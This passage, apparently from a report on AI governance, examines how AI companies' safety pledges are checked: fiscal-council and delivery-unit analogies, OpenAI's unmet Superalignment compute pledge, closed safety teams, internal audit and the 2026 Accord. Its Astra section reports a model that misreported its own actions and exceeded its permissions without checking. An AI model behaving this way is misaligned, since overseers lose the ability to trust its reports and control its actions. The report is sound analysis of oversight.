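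An AI company that assesses its own model before release is tempted to be optimistic, much as a finance ministry is when it forecasts the deficit. A government institute could act as a check, as the fiscal council does, by publishing its own assessment at the same time. But the deficit is known within about a year, which shows whether the council or the ministry was right, while there may never be an event that settles a disagreement between a company and an institute about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

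A country whose voters dislike debt may be more likely both to create a fiscal council and to balance its budget. An EU law of 2013 reduced this selection problem by requiring every euro country to have an independent body that monitors its budget rules, so even reluctant governments had to create one. However, many of those governments were cutting their deficits anyway after the debt crisis, which makes it hard to isolate the councils' effect.

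The design of fiscal councils seems to matter, as it does for banks. In *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (2014), Debrun and Kinda linked good budget performance to councils that were independent of politicians, assessed forecasts, had an explicit duty to monitor budget rules and were prominent in public debate. The last feature suggests that a body without a veto can still have influence through publicity, which, in the earlier formula, increases a government's loss from breaking its promise.

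A body set up by statute can lose its independence when a government has both the votes and the wish to change the law. Hungary created a respected council in 2009. The next year it criticised the plans of a newly elected government, whose majority in parliament then cut nearly all of the council's funding. The council's staff lost their jobs.

### Delivery units and the four-hour target

A delivery unit is a small team at the centre of government that pushes departments to deliver a leader's priorities. Tony Blair set up the best-known one, the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, in Britain in 2001 under Michael Barber. It agreed a few measurable targets with each department, collected frequent data on progress and helped to remove obstacles. Blair held regular meetings at which ministers had to explain their figures to him. The unit had little formal power, but everyone knew it acted for the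 prime minister. A new government closed it in 2010.

One of its priorities was waiting times in English hospitals. The target was for 98 per cent of emergency patients to go home or move to a ward within four hours of arriving. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) compared hospitals' results over time and found a large improvement in waiting times, with no evidence that hospitals had achieved it by neglecting other work or manipulating the figures.

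Others did find gaming, meaning behaviour that improves the number without improving what it stands for. Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) describes how some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the one week in 2003 when the government measured their performance. Some also kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because waiting time was counted only from when they came through the door. This is an example of the multitask problem, in which effort moves towards whatever outsiders measure.

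In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) studied how the four-hour target changed patients' waits. An unusually large number of patients left just before the four-hour mark. The economists estimated what the pattern would have been without the target by using patients whose waits it was unlikely to have affected. They concluded that the target cut waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected. It also led doctors to admit more people to wards, which ended the wait as the target measured it but was expensive and perhaps sometimes unnecessary.

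They also found that deaths among affected patients fell by 14 per cent, more likely because of the shorter waits than the extra admissions. A target can therefore do good even when it distorts decisions. The fall in deaths is stronger evidence of real improvement than the waiting times are, since hospitals had no target for deaths in the emergency department and could hardly fake them.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the Delivery Unit, because hospitals were also getting much more money in those years and managers who missed targets could lose their jobs. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper et al., 2008) compared waits for planned treatment in England with those in Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not punish managers in the same way. The share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland.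 This suggests that England's targets and penalties worked as a whole, but the comparison can't separate the unit's contribution from the threat of dismissal.

Governments in many other countries have copied the idea, often with less money and weaker data. DeliverEd, a research programme on delivery units and similar methods in education, found them in more than 80 countries and studied Ghana, Jordan, Pakistan, Sierra Leone and Tanzania in detail. The Education Commission, an international group that promotes schooling, and Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government ran the programme with British government funding. In *Delivery Approaches to Improving Policy Implementation* (2021), Williams and colleagues noted that there was little rigorous evidence on whether the approach works.

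They therefore broke the approach into separate functions: setting priorities and targets, monitoring progress, holding people to account, solving problems, and using the leader's backing. Two units with the same name may combine these functions quite differently, so a simple comparison of countries with and without a unit would mean little. Likewise, one AI safety team may only collect reports while another helps engineers fix the problems it finds.

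Monitoring alone may not be enough. For six years, the province of Punjab in Pakistan used regular data to flag schools and districts with poor results, so that senior officials could put pressure on them. In *Command and Can't Control*, Gulzar and colleagues found that flagging had no effect on schools or pupils. One possible reason is that the local staff under pressure did not have the means to fix the problems.

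A delivery unit would suit AI safety pledges with a countable result and a deadline, such as publishing a framework or testing every model before release, but it would be much less suited to the search for unknown dangers. A company that promised four weeks of testing before each launch might meet the target every time but spend the fourth week repeating easy tests. With England's emergency departments, economists could at least check the official figures against death records.

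### Surveys about who should own AI

Surveys are the weakest evidence here, because they record what managers think or report about their own organisations and don't follow what happens afterwards. But they are the only studies in this group about AI.

Smith (2026) argues in *Who should own AI?* that naming an owner matters less than building accountability into managers' authority, decisions and performance reviews. She draws on a survey of 2,891 European leaders by Catalyst, a nonprofit that promotes inclusive workplaces. The survey examined how companies assign responsibility for inclusive culture, and Smith applies the lesson to AI by analogy. She does not test whether companies with an AI owner keep more of their promises.

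Catalyst, which is funded partly by member companies, has an interest in the answer. It wrote the research for chief inclusion officers, among others, and they have a claim to take part in AI governance if it works best when many executives share it. Smith's advice is still compatible with the findings of Kalev and colleagues, because the affirmative action rules at the time of their study required government contractors to give the responsible officer authority, resources and access to top management, as well as a title.

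BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) brings together several earlier surveys, including BSI's 2025 survey of over 850 business leaders in eight countries. Only 24 per cent of those leaders reported having an AI governance programme. The report describes companies that have appointed a chief AI officer, given the job to an existing executive, formed a council or left it to individual business units. BSI finds little evidence that any of these arrangements consistently does better than the others or is best at preventing failures.

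BSI nevertheless says that having a named person in control brings "clarity, consistency and direction", but it doesn't compare companies that have one with companies that don't. BSI is Britain's national standards body, and it sells training in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Its report recommends both the standard and the training. The report's conclusion that no single arrangement is best also suits a standard that companies can adopt whatever their structure. But a firm that sells governance services has little to gain by admitting how little evidence there is, which makes the admission more believable.

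Among organisations less than five years old, 41 per cent had a dedicated person or team for AI compliance, compared with 63 per cent of older ones. Large companies were about twice as likely as small ones to have an AI governance programme. If a later survey found fewer AI failures at companies with such a person or team, this could be a selection effect, explained by the companies' age, size and experience of regulation.

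In a study of 3,000 companies, also cited in the report, 40 per cent had a board or committee overseeing AI, but only 12 per cent had a policy on human oversight of AI systems. Many boards may therefore be overseeing AI without having decided when a person must check its decisions. This could be decoupling, or companies may simply appoint a committee first and write policies later, and a single survey isn't enough to establish which.

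BSI says that companies usually create the post of chief AI officer to set AI strategy and speed up adoption. Surveys that count these officers as evidence of accountability could therefore be counting people whose main task is to get more AI into use.

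## Safety teams inside AI companies

A safety team inside an AI company usually depends on other people for computing power, staff and early access to models. If those people also have products to launch, the company can publicize the team heavily and then give it too few resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case, because OpenAI's promise included a specific figure and several people who knew what the team received later spoke to a journalist.

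### The 20 per cent pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). The team aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" over that period. Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

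Few AI safety pledges are as specific as OpenAI's, which gave an amount of compute, a period and the names of two people in charge. But those two, Sutskever and Leike, led only the research, while other executives decided how much compute they got. OpenAI did not say who would make sure they received the promised 20 per cent.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who all said that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI gave it a much smaller amount through its ordinary compute budget, which it reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did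 not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew's summary, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

The team still produced research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

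The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. If they are right, the team's authority depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues. Another source said the shortage dated from the start, which would mean that even Sutskever, a cofounder, could not get the company to provide the compute it had promised.

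Either account fits the theory of time-inconsistent promises. A company can easily offer a fifth of its chips in an announcement, but finds it harder to give them up whenever a product team asks for them. The company may also never have meant to hand over the chips, and nothing Kahn's sources described shows which explanation is right.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team's work into its broader research.

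Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted to focus much more on testing the models then in development and less on theories about controlling future ones. The pledge had been for future systems, though many researchers would defend that choice.

### Did OpenAI break the pledge?

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20 per cent, and described three ways to interpret it. The table compares each with the New Yorker's percentage, assuming that it and the pledge refer to the same stock of chips.

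| Reading of the pledge | Due in the team's first ten months | Would 1 or 2 per cent be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent in each of four years | 20 per cent throughout | No |
| 5 per cent a year for four years | About 4 per cent | No |
| 1 or 2 per cent a year at first, and most of it in the fourth year | 1 or 2 per cent | Yes |

Under the last interpretation, nobody can say the pledge was broken until the four years end in July 2027. A company could provide almost none of the compute for three years and still be on schedule, but the team that needed it lasted ten months.

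It is also unclear who was supposed to receive the compute. Near the top of its announcement, OpenAI introduced the new team and the 20 per cent in one sentence, and Kahn's sources understood the compute to be for the team. Further down, OpenAI dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment and said it expected "many teams to contribute". Compute used by another team could therefore count, provided the work concerned systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT was in addition to the new effort.

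The company later dropped that distinction. In a 2024 letter from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to honour the pledge. They requested the actual percentage of compute going to safety research only if the answer was no. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the senators OpenAI would uphold its promise of 20 per cent for "safety-related research over multiple years". According to NDTV, Altman posted the next day that the 20 per cent was for "safety efforts across the entire company", and that OpenAI had said so the previous July.

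The change in wording could matter more than any change in budgets. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company uses 2 per cent of its compute for research on controlling future systems and 12 per cent for testing and filtering its current products. It has delivered 2 of the promised 20 per cent under the 2023 wording, but 14 under the 2024 wording, which counts both kinds of work, even though the amount of work is the same.

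In another respect Altman's version may promise more, because he left out the words "secured to date". If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20 per cent of what it had secured by July 2023 would be only 2.5 per cent of what it had three years later, an eighth of what a promise of 20 per cent of current compute would require. For outsiders to check such a promise, a company would have to publish the amount of compute the percentage is based on, which activities count towards it and how much it has used on them so far.

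### Three more teams

Meta closed its Responsible AI team in November 2023, four months after signing the White House commitments. *Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team* (Davis, 2023) relays a report by The Information that most members moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said these employees would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. The team had existed since 2019 and looked for problems in how Meta trained its models. It had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before acting on its ideas, so closing it may have had less effect than the headlines suggested.

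Meta's promises about responsible AI at that time were mostly statements of principle, such as support for accountability and transparency, so nobody can measure whether it kept them. Its later record on definite promises is mixed. In February 2025 it published, on time, the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, and did so without the old team. But according to the Future of Life Institute, it has retreated from its pledge to pause.

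OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. He also wrote that the team's economists would join the company's new chief economist, other members would go to various teams, and some projects would pass to a new group called Mission Alignment. The team's closure removed a group whose job included telling OpenAI if it was unprepared, but it broke no promise that anyone could check, because OpenAI had made no measurable pledge about the team's work.

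OpenAI also disbanded the successor team, Mission Alignment, in early 2026, less than a year and a half after Altman had announced it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) presents the move as part of a wider integration of safety work into research and product groups. Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission that advanced AI should benefit everyone, which is quite different from testing or controlling models, so it is probably an exaggeration to count it as a third lost safety team at OpenAI.

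The projects that moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment then needed a third team in less than two years. Each time a company moves work like this, it can truthfully say that the work continues, but outsiders find it harder to tell who would be accountable if it stopped.

### When tests stopped a launch

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

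If a company's safety team is working, the company should not release a model when the team's specialists test it and find a problem. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers raised a problem with the model before OpenAI dropped the launch.

It is less clear who made the decision, because both accounts attribute it to OpenAI without naming a person or committee that had the final say, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee. Jain explained the decision in public, which suggests that the safety systems staff had influence, but the head of a team can explain a decision that the chief executive made. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman himself announced an earlier pause in August, when he said OpenAI was halting some model work after finding that its forthcoming Astra model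 might pose critical cybersecurity risks. If he also made the September decision, the safety staff had persuaded him but did not necessarily have the authority to stop a launch he wanted.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects that a private company should not decide whether to release a dangerous product. His objection is about who holds authority, so it would apply even if OpenAI always made the right choice.

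OpenAI also had reasons to stop that had little to do with its safety team. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI deploying new models without external safety checks, and that a US Senate hearing on rogue AI was due that week. Several security incidents over the summer had already embarrassed the company. In the earlier formula, q and L were both unusually high, and B was probably high too, since customers don't want a coding assistant that misreports its own work.

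The decision still hurt OpenAI, which lost time and some publicity. Anthropic launched a competing model on the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. But OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so it could still use much of what it had built. The case is good evidence that internal tests can change a launch when outsiders are watching closely. It is unknown whether the same staff would have prevailed with less outside attention.

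Axios reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was publicly insisting that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. That month it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Meta's reorganisation had done the opposite, moving responsible AI staff into product groups. Anthropic's move was presumably expensive, because those engineers stopped building features it could sell.

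Extra security engineers could help Anthropic keep its promise to protect model weights. Reliability work is harder to count as safety, because paying customers want a service that doesn't break down. The figure of 150 also counts staff, not finished work. Because management ordered the move, it is evidence of what executives can do when they choose to, but little evidence of whether a safety team could have made them do it.

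### What staff say in interviews

These cases are a poor sample of safety teams. Journalists write about resignations and cancelled launches, but rarely about a team that tests every model on schedule. Suppose that 90 of 100 teams deliver what their companies promised and 10 fail. If the press covers five of the failures and two of the successes, five of the seven reported cases will be failures, although the true failure rate is one in ten.

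Some failures also stay hidden. When Kahn was reporting, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or else lose shares they had already earned. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and OpenAI later told the senators that it would not enforce most of these agreements. Staff at other companies may be under similar pressure that no one has reported.

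Interview studies partly avoid this problem because researchers can recruit people from companies that have not been in the news. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry, across 19 organisations. Interviewees commonly described companies that acted only under outside pressure, lacked clear accountability, and had incentives that conflicted with responsible AI work. Some organisations were beginning to use company-wide frameworks and to look for problems before the public found them, but these practices were not yet widespread.

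*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 technology workers, most of whom worked to bring ethics into product development. It identifies three obstacles to that work. Companies put product launches first, so ethics staff struggled to get attention. Companies also rewarded what they could measure, and ethical quality is hard to measure. Finally, frequent reorganisations disrupted the relationships and the knowledge of other teams that ethics staff relied on.

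The second obstacle is the multitask problem as employees experience it. The third is reorganisation. A safety specialist who can get things done only by knowing the right engineers loses some of that influence in each reorganisation, even when nobody loses a job. Most theories of responsible bodies miss this because they treat a body as either existing or not. At OpenAI, the people working on the AGI Readiness projects that moved to Mission Alignment had to start again with new managers, though the company's records would show two teams with no gap between them.

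Ali and colleagues also found that workers took a personal risk when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Their companies had announced policies but left individuals to argue for them, so an objection could look like one employee being difficult. The researchers call this gap between policy and practice decoupling, and their study is some of the most direct evidence that it happens in AI companies. Formal power to delay a launch would remove some of the personal risk, because objecting would be part of the job.

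Both studies have small samples of volunteers, who may be unhappier than their colleagues. Most interviewees worked on issues such as fairness and privacy, at companies that already had someone responsible for them. The studies can therefore explain how a responsible body loses influence, but cannot show whether those companies would have done better or worse without one.

### Can product teams do the work instead?

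Companies that close a central team often say they are spreading its work across the organisation. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took this claim seriously after the Superalignment resignations, but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Altman and Brockman defended the structure by arguing that safety and capability research need a "very tight feedback loop".

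The argument for moving safety staff into engineering teams has some support. Safety staff who join engineers during training can change more than a separate group that sees only the finished model, and the diversity committees that Kalev and colleagues studied did at least as well as full-time specialists. Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed hoped to see responsible AI practices throughout their organisations. But they also wanted companies to change how they judged results and made decisions, and a company can reassign its safety staff without changing either.

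Spreading the work can succeed only if the people who inherit it stay, and many at OpenAI left. John Schulman, the cofounder who took over scientific leadership of alignment when Leike left, resigned within three months. He was one of eight safety researchers who had gone by that August, in addition to Sutskever and Leike (Fortune, 2024). Some would probably have left under any structure, because they no longer trusted the company's leaders. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, so the field may have lost less than OpenAI did.

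Microsoft is a clearer test because an executive explained the change before the company eliminated the team. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) describes an ethics and society team that had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 the company moved most of them to other groups, and the executive told staff that the work was shifting into individual product teams. He also said that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The team's remaining members, about seven people, found it harder to carry out their plans, and Microsoft eliminated their jobs the following March.

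Microsoft nevertheless had one of the highest scores on the White House commitments. It had kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules that product teams follow. OpenAI had closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams by the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it still had a head of safety systems. Because both companies still had some specialists, these cases show that a company can lose a well-known team and keep some of its promises, but not that it can manage without specialists.

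Ordinary engineers are unlikely to make up for the lack of a safety team on their own. For *It's About Power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21. They found that even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns, because of their employer's incentives or their own insecurity, such as a visa tied to the job. An engineer who has to do safety work while meeting a launch date faces the same incentives, with less time for that work and no colleague whose main job is to support them.

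Closeness to a launch may be what distinguished the safety staff in the Astra case from Superalignment. The Astra staff tested a model due out within weeks, so their findings were relevant to a decision executives had to make anyway. Superalignment studied systems that did not yet exist, and executives could put off its requests every quarter without delaying or breaking anything they could see. Spreading responsibility among product teams should therefore work better for tests before release than for research on future systems, which no product team needs in order to ship.

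OpenAI could test this by calculating how much compute each team used on superintelligence alignment in each year from July 2023. The figures would show whether the research received more compute after May 2024 than the central team had received before.

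## Board committees, safety officers and outside auditors

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could not tell whether its safety staff had the power to stop the launch or had only persuaded the chief executive. A checking body that answers to the board or to someone outside the company should depend less on persuading the chief executive. The six companies that signed the 2026 Accord have promised to set up such bodies. Their plan resembles a structure common in banking, and some AI companies already had their own safety officers, committees or trusts.

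### The three-lines model

In what risk managers call the three-lines model, the first line is the staff who make the product and run the controls that keep it safe. The second line gives them specialist advice, but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, a permanent team that assesses the other two and reports directly to the board. Outside auditors and regulators can add checks.

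*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI companies could use the three-lines model. Each research lead would be responsible for the risks of their own project. A single executive, such as the chief technology officer, would be responsible for all of them, because splitting that job between two executives could dilute responsibility. Risk and legal specialists would form the second line. Internal auditors, the third line, would test whether the first two had missed anything, for example by hiring outsiders to attack an AI system.

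Schuett gives three main reasons for adopting the model. It could reveal risks that nobody is handling because two teams each assume the other is managing them. It could expose safety practices that look good on paper but don't work. It would also give directors a source of information other than the executives they oversee. Most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. He cites the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 and reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett admits that nobody can tell whether internal auditors would have changed what happened.

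Auditors could also check promises to pause, because a pause is so expensive that the staff who judge a model's safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company is following its safety framework or treating it as a formality. When he wrote, the leading developers did not seem to have an internal audit team, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee, though he was relying on public information.

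There is little evidence that the model reduces risk, and Schuett found no high-quality study of the question. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but many financial companies adopted it after the 2008 crisis because regulators recommended it. There is slightly more evidence on internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. However, the sample was small, and the survey measured perceived risk rather than actual risk.

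Critics object that several layers of checking create a false sense of security, and that the second line may see only what the first chooses to show it. Suppose that each of three lines misses 40 per cent of the faults in a model. If they miss faults independently of one another, only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 per cent of faults get past all three. But if the second and third lines only read the first line's reports, they can't find anything it missed, and 40 per cent still get through. Extra lines therefore add little unless each can examine the model and the company's records for itself.

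### The Accord's four layers

The Accord's four layers correspond roughly to the three lines, an outside auditor and the board. On 3 December 2026, members of the federal AI task force met the signatories and set dates for each layer. Reuters reported the dates, citing a White House statement.

| Role in the three-lines model | Layer of the Accord | What is due, and when |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Internal controls on models during training and use | A process for introducing them, announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
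| Second line, or perhaps third | Internal team that checks the controls | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside assurance | Independent auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board | Independent committee of directors | First review of compliance by 31 January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But the board committee deadline is worded more weakly than the others, since the companies only "will aim" to have the committees meet by the end of January. As of 4 December, none of the deadlines had arrived.

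The deadlines are also in an odd order. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for the minimum standards that those auditors would presumably check. The committees' first review is due on the same day as the standards, so they can confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of rules, but probably not whether the rules work.

It is unclear whether the internal team belongs to the second line or the third. In the text that The Western Journal reprints, the board committee receives reports from "internal and external auditors", which suggests the team is meant to be a third line. But the companies have not said who will appoint its head or set the staff's pay. If the chief executive does both, the team is closer to a second line, and the company will have no internal auditors independent of management.

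Independent directors may not be fully independent. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace directors whose committee opposed him.

The Accord also leaves out most of what would make an audit reliable. National Law Review points out that it sets no auditor qualifications, independence rules or testing methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. It doesn't specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The review considers these gaps understandable in a short voluntary agreement, but calls them the Accord's main weakness. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and outsiders could not easily tell without published reports.

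The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. It likes that companies can choose auditors who don't need a government licence, because this avoids the usual problems of state licensing. After an accident, courts could also use the audits to distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake, but only if the auditors had examined the relevant part of the company and kept good records.

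Auditors could look at very different things. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish three levels:

| Level | What auditors examine | How long the findings stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards block harmful output | Shortest, because models and methods of attack change quickly |
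| System | Access controls, monitoring, protection of model weights | Longer |
| Governance | Who can approve a release, raise a concern or override an objection | Longest |

Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and can delay a launch. Audits of governance are cheaper, and only they would establish who had the final say over a model such as Astra. When Gomez and colleagues wrote, AI companies already paid outsiders to test particular models and certify their security, but there was little evidence that anyone checked whether the companies followed their own safety frameworks.

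The Accord's wording would allow any of the three. The outside auditor has to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection" work, and a company could satisfy this with a narrow review of its monitoring software. The Accord also sets no audit frequency. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would miss about two of every three releases.

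### Who would enforce it?

The Accord has no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise it, as National Law Review notes, but government officials are tracking what the companies do. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord. Another official is building a system for companies to report security breaches and other incidents. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate corrections, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

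The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take action against companies that mislead consumers, is the agency most likely to enforce the Accord. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's commentary on the 2023 White House commitments, argues that the FTC can treat a broken public pledge as deception. The FTC has already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes for protecting Europeans' personal data. Vague wording isn't a complete defence, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement gives an ordinary consumer.

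The Cato Institute thinks the same argument could apply to the Accord. Some of its promises would be much easier to enforce than others. If a company falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, the FTC could prove it. A promise of "robust" controls would be harder to enforce because nobody has defined "robust". The Cato Institute asks who would decide what counts as robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action.

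The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that a statement is legally deceptive only if it is "material" and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A statement is generally material if it could affect what a consumer buys or does. A business customer might choose a model because an auditor had approved it, but few people choose a chatbot because the company has a board committee.

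The current FTC may be willing to try to hold AI companies to their commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Ferguson is a vice chair of the AI task force, which is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. That role may let him learn early about broken promises, but he also has a stake in the Accord appearing to work.

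Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes a decision that suggests the opposite. The FTC reopened its case against Rytr, whose AI tool could write customer reviews, and cancelled the order restricting the company. The FTC concluded that the order would burden AI innovation and that the original complaint did not show a violation. But the case was about what customers might do with the tool. The FTC had not accused Rytr of breaking a safety pledge, so the decision is weak evidence of how it would treat a company that did.

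This kind of enforcement can only hold companies to what they have said. A developer that never signed the Accord has made no promise for the FTC to enforce, and a signatory's lawyers have good reason to prefer "will aim to" over "will". Stronger enforcement could therefore lead companies to make fewer and vaguer promises.

### OpenAI's committee and its joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after it disbanded the Superalignment team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was at first a member, so he helped oversee his own management. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all OpenAI directors. OpenAI said the committee could delay a launch until it was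 satisfied about safety.

The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. Under the terms announced by Delaware's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk limits would permit it. Its chair sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and can observe the company's board meetings but can't be a member of that board. When the company's directors decide safety questions, they have to consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits. OpenAI also has to tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

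On paper, this committee meets more of the conditions for an effective body than most. It has authority, a chair with some independence, and state officials somebody could complain to. But little is known about how it has used its powers. OpenAI said the committee reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released in September 2024. In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask to delay a release, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

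The committee could have influence even if it has never stopped a launch. Managers who expect a veto may fix a problem before the committee meets, or drop a model themselves. But a committee that approves everything would also have stopped no launches. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how many launches the committee had reviewed, how often it had asked for changes and how often it got them. OpenAI could publish these numbers without revealing anything about a model's weaknesses.

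Managers can get around a safety body's veto. Microsoft and OpenAI had earlier set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve releases of their most capable models. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors at a meeting in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

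These episodes support Schuett's argument for giving directors their own source of information. The safety board could refuse a release, but OpenAI's directors depended on the chief executive to tell them whether anyone had sought its approval. Toner found out because she happened to check. An internal auditor would have had a duty to compare each release with the safety board's records. In the Accord's structure, either the internal team or the outside auditor could make this comparison, but neither is required to.

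### Anthropic's officer, trust and pause pledge

Anthropic divides oversight among a named officer, its board and a trust. Under its October 2024 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the framework, received reports of possible breaches and decided with the chief executive whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to share those decisions with the board and the trust. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the company's chief science officer, took over the post that month, which put him in both the first and second lines in Schuett's terms.

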